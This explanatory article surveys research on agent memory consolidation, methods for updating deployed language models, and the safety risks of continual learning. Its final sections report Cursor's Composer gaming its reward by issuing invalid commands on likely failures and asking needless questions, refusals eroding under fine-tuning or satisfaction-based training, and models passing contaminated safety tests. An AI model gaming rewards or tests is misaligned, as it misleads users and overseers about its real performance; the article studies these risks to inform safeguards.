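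In one experiment, GPT-5.4 went repeatedly through 19 puzzles that it had solved without memory. It saw the correct solution to each puzzle in turn and updated its lessons each time. By the tenth round, its accuracy on these puzzles had fallen from 100 percent to about 54 percent, or 10 of the 19 in the run that the paper describes. (The abstract gives 54 percent as the share that the model failed, but according to the results it is the share that the model still solved.) When GPT-5.4 instead wrote its lessons in one pass from all the solutions together, it solved 18. Over ten repetitions of the experiment the gap was smaller, with average accuracy of 70 percent when it wrote the lessons in one pass and 56 percent when it updated them after each solution.

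Part of the fall from 100 percent comes from how the researchers chose the puzzles. GPT-5.4 does not solve the same puzzle every time, so it would probably score lower on a second attempt at puzzles chosen because it had solved them, whatever was in memory. A larger test, with 33 puzzles and ten runs, gives a fairer baseline. GPT-5.4 averaged 58.5 percent without memory, 55.1 percent after one round of consolidation and 38.5 percent after ten. Repeated rewriting lowered the score by about 20 points, which is less than the first experiment suggests but still a large drop given that every lesson came from a correct solution.

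The same thing happened in WebShop, a simulated online shop. The score of an agent that distilled its episodes into workflows fell from 0.64 after 8 examples to 0.20 after 128, the same score it got without memory. Performance with raw episodes held up as their number grew. In a related experiment, one workflow advised the agent to go to the next page of results until a suitable product appeared, without defining "suitable". In many attempts, agents kept turning pages and bought nothing. Deleting only this workflow raised the number of perfect purchases from 7 to 14 out of 50 for GPT-5.4-mini and from 18 to 23 for GPT-5-mini.

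Zhang and colleagues also tested four newer models in a general coding agent that could freely inspect, revise and delete its notes. The table shows the percentage of 50 ARC-AGI Stream puzzles each model solved.

| Model | No memory | Best score | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

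All four improved and then declined. Two ended below their score without memory, one ended exactly at it, and Claude Sonnet 5 kept nearly half of its gain. The best score is the highest of several measurements, so chance alone would produce some decline from it, but is unlikely to produce a decline of 22 points.

The length of the memory does not explain these results, since padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens lowered accuracy by less than four points. The results also differ from the forgetting that occurs in neural networks when their training data change, because the puzzles stayed the same throughout. Mixing different tasks usually protects a network from that forgetting, but here it made the lessons worse.

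### Which part of the update does the damage

To find out which part of the process damages the lessons, Zhang and colleagues restricted what GPT-5.4 could do at each update. They gave it one solved puzzle at a time and, after 400 updates, tested it on new puzzles of the same six kinds. GPT-5.4 scored 38.6 percent without memory.

| What the model does at each update | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| Rewrites its lessons | 43.2 |
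| Adds lessons, with the old ones in view | 50.0 |
| Adds and deletes lessons, with the old ones in view | 64.0 |
| Adds lessons without seeing the old ones | 70.0 |
| Keeps the solved puzzles and writes no lessons | 76.6 |

Rewriting did the most harm, and deletion helped. The model also wrote better lessons when it couldn't see its earlier ones, probably because mistakes in the old lessons carried over into the new ones. With eight puzzles per update, mistakes had fewer chances to build up, and hiding the old lessons no longer helped. Hiding them also filled the memory with duplicates, until it was too long for the model to read. The middle three figures have no error estimates, and scores in similar tests varied by several points between runs, so the order of neighbouring rows is less certain than the overall trend.

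Letting an agent decide when to consolidate examples into lessons did not consistently improve its accuracy. One GPT-5.4 agent had to turn every new batch of examples into lessons, while another could keep examples as they were, delete them or consolidate them. The second agent filled its memory with raw examples, wrote few lessons and generally solved more puzzles over 400 steps. But when the researchers repeated the experiment ten times, its final accuracy was higher with one puzzle per update (49.0 percent against 43.2) and lower with eight (39.8 against 47.8) and with 32 (55.4 against 59.0). The benefit of memory came from the raw examples. An agent that could read only its lessons did no better than one without memory, and an agent that could keep and delete examples but not write lessons did at least as well as one that could do all three.

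Storing raw episodes also worked well in ALFWorld, where GPT-5.4-mini solved 52 percent of tasks without memory, 57 to 75 percent with three methods that consolidate lessons, and 91 percent with a store of past episodes. In AppWorld, where agents operate simulated phone apps, a consolidation method did best for some models but not for others.

### How good lessons go bad

A model may base a lesson on episodes that do not belong together. In one run, GPT-5.4 went through 19 puzzles of all six kinds ten times and ended up with a single lesson, which was to find a frame, keep the objects inside it and hollow them out. When it was then given a puzzle that only required erasing everything of one colour, it looked for a frame, hollowed out what was inside and produced an empty grid. It failed all ten test grids, although it passed all ten without the lesson. GPT-5.4 can tell the six kinds apart,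 but this takes time. When it was free to keep raw examples, it needed 568 before its memory covered every kind, but forced consolidation gave it only eight new examples before each decision.

Rewriting a lesson can also remove the conditions under which it applies. One of GPT-5.4's lessons about frames originally included a note that the objects inside sometimes have to be mirrored. In later versions, the model replaced mirroring with recolouring, and then recolouring with moving the objects, although each variation was correct for some puzzles.

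The ALFWorld lessons deteriorated further. GPT-5.4 wrote ten good lessons, and the weaker GPT-5-nano then rewrote the memory 200 times. An early version contained the useful fact that cooling an object is easier than heating it, because the agent doesn't have to put it inside the appliance. The final version had lost this fact, and 21 of its 38 lessons began with advice to always light the target with the desk lamp, which is useful in only a sixth of the test tasks. The strongest agent solved 41 of 48 tasks with the original lessons, 22 with the final ones and 19 with none. A better model might have preserved more, although GPT-5.4 also loses conditions, as the frame lesson shows.

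When the stream contains only one kind of task, agents tend to store lessons that are too specific to the examples they have seen. These agents still solved exact repetitions of earlier puzzles but failed on simple variations. One ALFWorld lesson was to put a heated mug in the cabinet, although the correct destination in other tasks of the same type is the countertop or the fridge.

### Why both findings can be true

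Kim and colleagues found that abstract lessons work better than raw logs, while Zhang and colleagues found nearly the opposite. Their tests differed in how closely the memories matched the new tasks. Kim and colleagues took every memory from a different benchmark, so the details of a log rarely fitted the new task and sometimes did harm. Zhang and colleagues used new tasks of the same kinds as the stored ones, so the details were useful.

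The studies also tested different kinds of abstraction. Each insight in the coding study came from one episode and never changed. The closest equivalent on ARC-AGI Stream is the agent that added lessons without seeing or rewriting its old ones, which scored 70 percent, compared with 38.6 percent without memory. The memory copilot also works from the original episodes, which it retrieves and condenses when a new task arrives. Even the episode store that did so well in ALFWorld contained summaries, which a model had written once for each episode. Lessons thus seem to work when a model writes them directly from the original episodes, and to deteriorate when it keeps writing them from earlier lessons.

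Rewriting can also improve recall. In *Can an LLM dream?* (2026), an agent that rewrote its text memory recalled 76 percent of what it was asked about, compared with 14 percent for one that did not. Deliberately corrupting 40 percent of the details during rewriting reduced recall to 60 percent. The test measured recall of past information, for which a tidy record may be enough, not the ability to apply a lesson to a new task.

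### Keeping both

If episodes help with familiar tasks and lessons with unfamiliar ones, an agent should benefit from keeping both. *LifeMem* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026) stores both. It groups episodes that follow the same procedure, even if they come from different environments, and writes a lesson, called a skill, for each group. For a new task, it gives the agent similar episodes from the same environment and the skills of those episodes' groups.

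The system also tries to prevent wrong groupings. It represents each episode as a list of numbers, scaled so that the list has length 1 as a vector, and measures how alike the episodes in a group are by

R = ‖(x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)/n‖

R is 1 if all the vectors are identical. If half point in one direction and half at a right angle to it, R is about 0.71. A group splits when it has more than 50 episodes and R is below 0.95.

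Qiu and colleagues had the system learn from ten environments in sequence, including household tasks, web searches and customer service. The table shows GPT-4o-mini's average score afterwards.

| Memory | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 28.8 |
| Skills only | 37.6 |
| Episodes only | 42.8 |
| Both | 44.1 |

In these familiar environments, most of the benefit came from the episodes, and adding skills to them gained only 1.3 points. On new kinds of tasks, nearly all the benefit came from skills. In a fact-checking test that used a familiar encyclopedia, the agent's success rate was 40 percent without memory, 47 percent with skills alone and 49 percent with both. In a test of airline customer service, it rose from 32 to 38 percent with skills, and episodes added nothing. The paper also lists the airline task among the training data, so it may not have been entirely new. The earlier studies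 would predict this pattern, which here appears within a single system.

Organising the memory also reduced interference. As the system learned later tasks, its scores on earlier ones rose by an average of 5.7 percent. Scores fell by 7.0 percent with a method that stored only episodes and did not group them, because the right episodes become harder to find as the store grows. But LifeMem's performance depends on the order of its tasks. Its score fell to 39.6 when tasks arrived in random order, and rose to 41.6 when the system collected five episodes before each update. Keeping both kinds of memory can still lower scores. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 48 on web browsing without memory and 34 with LifeMem, and the other memory methods in the comparison lowered its score by about as much.

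Other designs protect the evidence behind a lesson. The system in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* links every lesson to its original episode, which it never alters, so an agent that doubts the lesson about the lamp can look up what happened. The system does not revise or delete lessons either, so contradictory ones can accumulate, and the agent has to decide which applies. In *Use and Disuse* (2026), the agent retells events in less detail each time it consolidates, but it keeps general knowledge intact, including every relation and identifying detail, unless a later statement revises it.

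An agent can also judge its memories by their results. *APEx* (2026) records a win rate for each stored case, which is the share of its uses that succeeded. Like the running average in the guessing game, this measure responds slowly to change. If the email to Ana worked 40 times and then failed four times after Ben took over, its win rate is still 91 percent. Counting only recent uses would reveal the problem sooner, but the agent would be more likely to drop a good memory after a run of bad luck.

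None of these studies changes a fact or rule partway through and measures how quickly the agent adapts. After Ben's appointment, most of the stored episodes about the Lisbon budget still involve Ana, so an agent relying on a large store of accurate records would keep suggesting the wrong name. Linking lessons to dated episodes could help. If head office took over the budgets, an agent could look up the episodes that support the old rule and see that they all happened before the change.

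## Updating deployed models under different kinds of change

Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant built on a commercial language model, and Ben takes over the Lisbon office a month after the model's release. The assistant can get this information from a document it looks up, a note it saved earlier, or updated weights. Developers already use all three, but a comparison of eight updating methods suggests that no method suits every kind of change. Updating the weights also creates a safety problem, because the developer tested the old ones.

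### How released models stay current

The largest models keep the same weights after release. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, each identifier for Claude, the company's family of language models, refers to the same unchanged model throughout its lifetime. Anthropic changes the weights by releasing a successor. Claude Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September 2026, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next version on 9 November.

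A new version doesn't necessarily contain newer facts. Anthropic's *Models overview* listed June 2026 for Fable 5.1, apparently as its training data cutoff, and Anthropic later listed the same month for Fable 5.2. If Ben took over in July, neither version learned about it in training. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* warns that a model may give inaccurate answers about events after its cutoff.

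Retrieval fills much of this gap. A program searches the web or a company's documents and adds what it finds to the prompt. Transformer's January 2026 article *Teaching AI to learn* describes retrieval as universal among AI companies. Written memory is also standard. According to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, Claude and ChatGPT summarise past conversations in a user profile and read it at the start of each new conversation.

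Some companies change the weights of a product between major releases. By March 2026, Cursor, which makes software for programmers, was retraining its coding model Composer on data from live use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current model, converts users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights by reinforcement learning, then tests and releases the result. In one comparison, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 percent more often after such training, and users sent dissatisfied replies 3.13 percent less often. Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version of Tab, its model for suggesting edits, and collect data for the next training step. These results concern how well the models respond to programmers and don't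 show whether they learn new facts.

| Way of updating | Where the news about Ben goes | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Weights | Standard |
| Retrieval | A document added to the prompt | Standard |
| Written memory | A note added to the prompt | Standard |
| Frequent retraining on live use | Weights that all users share | In use at Cursor |
| Learning during a conversation | Weights specific to a user or session | Experimental |

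Titans and Hope are two experimental designs from Google Research. Titans adds a small memory network that changes its weights when the input is surprising, while the main model stays fixed. Hope has blocks of weights that update at different speeds, so fast blocks can learn new information while slow ones preserve older knowledge. This resembles the division between facts and relations, although the design doesn't make the slow blocks store relations. The largest Titans experiment used a model with 760 million parameters, and the largest Hope model trained from scratch had 1.3 billion. Such designs are also expensive to run because a company normally serves many users at once with a single set of weights.

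Whether weights need to change at all is disputed. Better search and longer prompts may be enough for most work, but *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that a model reading a prompt probably recombines representations it already has, whereas training could form new abstractions. A note can tell the assistant Ben's name but may not be enough to teach it a kind of relation that is new to it.

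### A common test for eight methods

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight ways to update Qwen3-8B, a small language model. The model goes through K stages in a fixed order, and after each one the researchers test it on every stage, including those still to come. If R(i, j) is the accuracy on stage j after training on stage i, and R(0, j) is the accuracy of the original model, then

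backward transfer = 1/(K − 1) × Σ [R(K, k) − R(k, k)], for k from 1 to K − 1

forward transfer = 1/(K − 1) × Σ [R(k − 1, k) − R(0, k)], for k from 2 to K

Backward transfer measures how later training affects performance on earlier stages, and is negative if the model forgets. Forward transfer measures how much earlier training helps with a stage the model hasn't trained on yet. Suppose the accuracies, in percent, are as follows.

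| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40 | 30 | 50 |
| After stage 1 | 60 | 32 | 50 |
| After stage 2 | 58 | 55 | 54 |
| After stage 3 | 52 | 51 | 70 |

Backward transfer is the average of 52 − 60 and 51 − 55, or −6 points. Forward transfer is the average of 32 − 30 and 54 − 50, or 3 points.

Forward transfer comes closer to testing abstraction, because a model can improve on an unseen stage only through something the stages share, even if that is just the answer format. Backward transfer counts all forgetting as a loss, even when the forgotten fact is out of date.

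| Method | What it changes | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| GEPA | Prompt | A language model reflects on errors, rewrites the prompt and keeps the versions that score best. |
| ACE | Written playbook | A language model adds, keeps or drops pieces of advice. |
| SFT | All weights | The model trains on the correct answers (ordinary fine-tuning). |
| SDFT | All weights | The model learns the new stage under a penalty that holds its predictions close to those of its previous version. |
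| GRPO | All weights | The model answers each question several times, and training favours the answers that score above the group's average. |
| SDPO | All weights | The previous version writes several answers, and training favours the high-scoring ones over the low-scoring ones. |
| Cartridges | Attached memory | The model writes questions and answers about the material, and training compresses them into a memory that precedes each prompt. |
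| In-place TTT | A few layers, temporarily | The model adjusts some weights while reading an input and resets them before the next. |

The researchers adapted SDFT and SDPO for this test, so the results may not apply to the original versions. Training was also brief, with 500 examples and about 16 updates per stage for the four methods that change all the weights. Cartridges and In-place TTT had an advantage because they trained on material from all stages so far, while the other methods used only the current stage.

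### Moving to a new domain

In the first test, the model learned to use software tools, then to answer questions about company finances, and then about biology. GEPA improved quickly on finance but fell back almost to its starting level during the biology stage. SDFT was the only method that finished at or above the original model's scores on all three tasks. Cartridges and In-place TTT hardly improved on any of them.

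Differences in answer format may explain some of GEPA's forgetting. Each task required its own format, and correct answers in the wrong format received no credit, so a prompt rewritten for biology could fail on finance even though the model's knowledge was intact. The test allowed only one prompt at a time, but because GEPA never changes the weights, a developer could save the finance prompt and reuse it for finance questions, much as mixing past posteriors lets a learner return to an earlier expert.

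### Replacing facts that have changed

To test how methods handle changed facts, the researchers compared copies of Wikipedia from 20 November 2025 and the first days of December, January and February. For each of the three periods between copies, they collected 500 triples for training and 50 for testing in which the last entity had changed. They also set aside 50 facts that stayed the same throughout. A good method should improve on the changed facts without getting worse on the stable ones. The scores below run from 0 to 1, and an answer counted as correct if enough of its words matched the right answer.

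GEPA had the highest scores on changed facts, 0.18 for the first period and 0.24 for the third, because it wrote new facts directly into the prompt. But its score on stable facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. The procedure for choosing prompts rewarded correct answers about changed facts and never tested stable ones, so it did not penalize prompts that made the model worse on stable facts. SDFT's score on stable facts fell from 0.30 to 0.15, although its penalty is supposed to preserve old knowledge. GRPO gained an average of 1.6 points on changed facts, and 6.2 points in the second period, without a matching loss on stable facts. There were only 50 stable facts, so GEPA's loss amounts to three facts and SDFT's to seven or eight.

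A cleaned version of the test casts doubt on these losses. Many Wikipedia edits do not replace a fact. One question gave Buenos Aires as the new answer for São Paulo's twin city, but a city can have several twins, so adding one doesn't make the others wrong. The cleaned test therefore includes only relations with a single verifiable answer, leaves out edits that a language model judged cosmetic, and gives partial credit for partly correct answers. On this version, SDFT's score on stable facts stayed level, as did SDPO's apart from a mild drift. SFT and SDFT also learned almost none of the changed facts, while GRPO and SDPO scored about 0.22 in the last period, compared with 0.17 for the original model. The evidence that SDFT fails to learn new facts is therefore stronger than the evidence that it damages old ones.

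Even this conclusion depends on how the test worked. The paper lists training facts and test facts separately. If they do not overlap, a model could learn every fact it trained on and still improve little on the test. GRPO is also limited because it can reinforce a new fact only if the model produces it in one of its eight attempts. The model might guess a twin city, but it is unlikely to guess that Ben runs the Lisbon office.

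The answer to each question was the changed entity itself, so the questions did not test related facts that the change affects. The eight methods did not include retrieval, although it is the usual way to supply recent facts to a released model.

### Following a slow and noisy trend

The third test used 10-K filings, the annual reports of companies listed in the United States. The model read each filing and predicted whether the company's share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. It trained on about 500 filings from each year from 2015 to 2020, in chronological order, and was tested on 50 filings per year. The original model was right about half the time. Each filing contains only a weak signal, and some patterns stopped holding when Covid arrived, so a learner has to retain the patterns that persist from year to year and ignore the rest.

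Methods anchored to their own past state did best on future years. SDFT's accuracy rose to about 62 percent on future years and stayed near 50 percent on past years. SDPO also held up on future years, and Cartridges stayed around 55 to 58 percent on both past and future years. GEPA, ACE and GRPO got worse on future years. GEPA added generic advice about financial analysis to its prompt. GRPO's rewards depended on price movements that were mostly noise, so training may have reinforced answers that were right by luck.

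The evidence for SDFT is weak. After the model trains on 2019, the only future year left is 2020, with 50 filings. An accuracy of 62 percent means 31 correct answers, and random guessing would do at least that well about 6 percent of the time, so one such result among the eight methods compared would be unsurprising. A model could also score well by predicting "up" more often if most of those prices rose. If SDFT had learned a lasting pattern, it would probably beat guessing on the earlier years too. The results for Cartridges are steadier, but it had all the earlier filings to draw on.

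### Why one setting cannot suit both

The conflict between slow trends and changed facts is the same trade-off as in choosing a step size or a window, so it does not depend on these particular scores. Suppose that after each stage, a model's new belief is 80 percent old belief and 20 percent new evidence. If the evidence varies at random around a fixed value, this averaging eventually cuts the noise to a third. But if Ben replaces Ana, the model gives Ben a probability of 0.2 after one stage, 0.36 after two and 0.49 after three, and Ben becomes more probable than Ana only after the fourth.

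A penalty like SDFT's therefore helps with a slow trend but delays the correction of a fact. A developer who applies one penalty to the whole model has to compromise between the two. CountTRuCoLa, the forecasting program with explicit rules, avoids this by learning a separate rate of forgetting for each rule. None of the eight methods does this, because a language model's weights are not labelled as facts or trends.

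### When the agent changes its own surroundings

In the last test, the changes came from the agent's own actions. The agent worked through chains of tasks in web applications such as Gmail, where it might create a label, rename it and then apply the renamed label to an email. A program checked the application's state after every step, and a chain counted as a success only if every step succeeded.

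This test covered only two methods, each with a different model. ACE's playbook raised Qwen3-32B's success rate on three-step chains from 32.4 to 46.5 percent. There was no separate set of test chains, so some of the gain may come from advice about chains the agent had already attempted. The smaller Qwen3-8B could not complete any chain longer than one step before fine-tuning on successful runs by larger models. Afterward, it completed 40 percent of three-step, 20 percent of five-step and 6.7 percent of ten-step chains.

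The researchers attribute the decline partly to the growing record the agent has to track. But the fine-tuned model's results are close to what we would expect if each step succeeded about three times in four, regardless of the chain's length. The applications worked the same way throughout, so the agent had to track a changing state but never revise a rule.

All four tests used small models, and seven of the eight methods were run only on Qwen3-8B. The researchers caution that larger models, or models that reason at length before answering, may behave differently.

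### When safety tests go out of date

Before releasing Fable 5.1, Anthropic tested it for biological, cybersecurity and other risks, and METR, an independent evaluator, ran some of its own tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports mixed results on its standard safety evaluations compared with the previous version, so even a carefully prepared update can perform worse on some of them. Frequent updates leave much less time for testing. If a company released a new version every five hours, a two-week evaluation would end about 67 versions later.

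*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes how refusals might erode without any attack. A coding assistant refuses a risky request, and the user replies that they are a security professional. Most users who object have legitimate reasons. If the assistant trains on user satisfaction, it gradually learns to comply whenever someone objects, and the original test of its refusals no longer reflects its behavior. The scenario is hypothetical, but several experiments have demonstrated its individual elements.

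In *RefusalGuard* (2026), ten harmful training examples were enough to weaken refusals in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. As training went on, harmful requests activated the model's internal signals for refusal less strongly, and more attacks succeeded. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) cites two 2024 studies in which fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened safety behaviour. *SafeAnchor* (2026) addresses the loss of safety behaviour that builds up as a model adapts to one domain after another.

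Live training can teach a model bad habits, as happened with Cursor's Composer. Cursor originally discarded attempts in which Composer issued an invalid command, so these attempts never lowered its reward. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Since many users share the weights, such a habit affects far more of them than a bad lesson in one agent's notes.

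Jackson and colleagues argue that live use also makes these problems easier to catch. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users notice when their work isn't done. Cursor found through monitoring that the model was asking too many questions, and changed the reward. But this protection works only if the fault annoys users, and they may be pleased with an assistant that has become too willing to comply.

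### Safeguards and their costs

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes limiting how far a model may drift from its tested state before it is evaluated again. Limiting the number of training examples would not be enough, because ten examples changed Llama's behaviour, so developers would need a measure of drift that reflects behaviour. A strict limit would also slow updates to facts that have changed, as SDFT's penalty does.

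Another proposal is to keep safety behaviour in a stable part of the model and let only the rest learn. Current networks have no such division, since the same weights support both refusals and other abilities. Detailed logs of every update would help investigators trace a fault, but only after it had occurred. Regulators could also monitor a model continuously, which would require lasting access to its weights and training data. If test questions got into that data, the model might learn to pass the tests without becoming safer.

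Other methods change how the model is trained. RefusalGuard constrains updates to preserve the internal structure behind refusals, while the sample-selection method uses gradients to choose which examples to train on. Leaving out examples that would disturb safety behaviour could also prevent the model from learning something it needs.

Developers might check directly whether the mechanisms behind refusals have survived an update, instead of repeating thousands of test questions. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests that this could require few enough resources to do after every batch of updates and might reveal damage before behaviour changes, though it acknowledges that the necessary tools do not yet exist. *SafeEvo* (2026) tracked the circuits (groups of connected components) that produce refusals in Llama-3-8B during safety training. The model had several working refusal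 circuits that shared only some components, and after a few rounds of training the main circuit's similarity to the original was only about 0.60. A monitor that watched one circuit could therefore raise an alarm when refusals were intact, or even when training had improved them.

Keeping the weights fixed avoids these problems, but a model can still behave unsafely when facts change. Suppose the company's assistant may show salary records only to the person who runs the office. If it still treats Ana as that person after Ben's appointment, it will show the records to Ana and refuse them to Ben, and a test written while Ana was in charge will count both answers as correct. A better test would change the manager in the company's records and check whether the assistant's answers change too.
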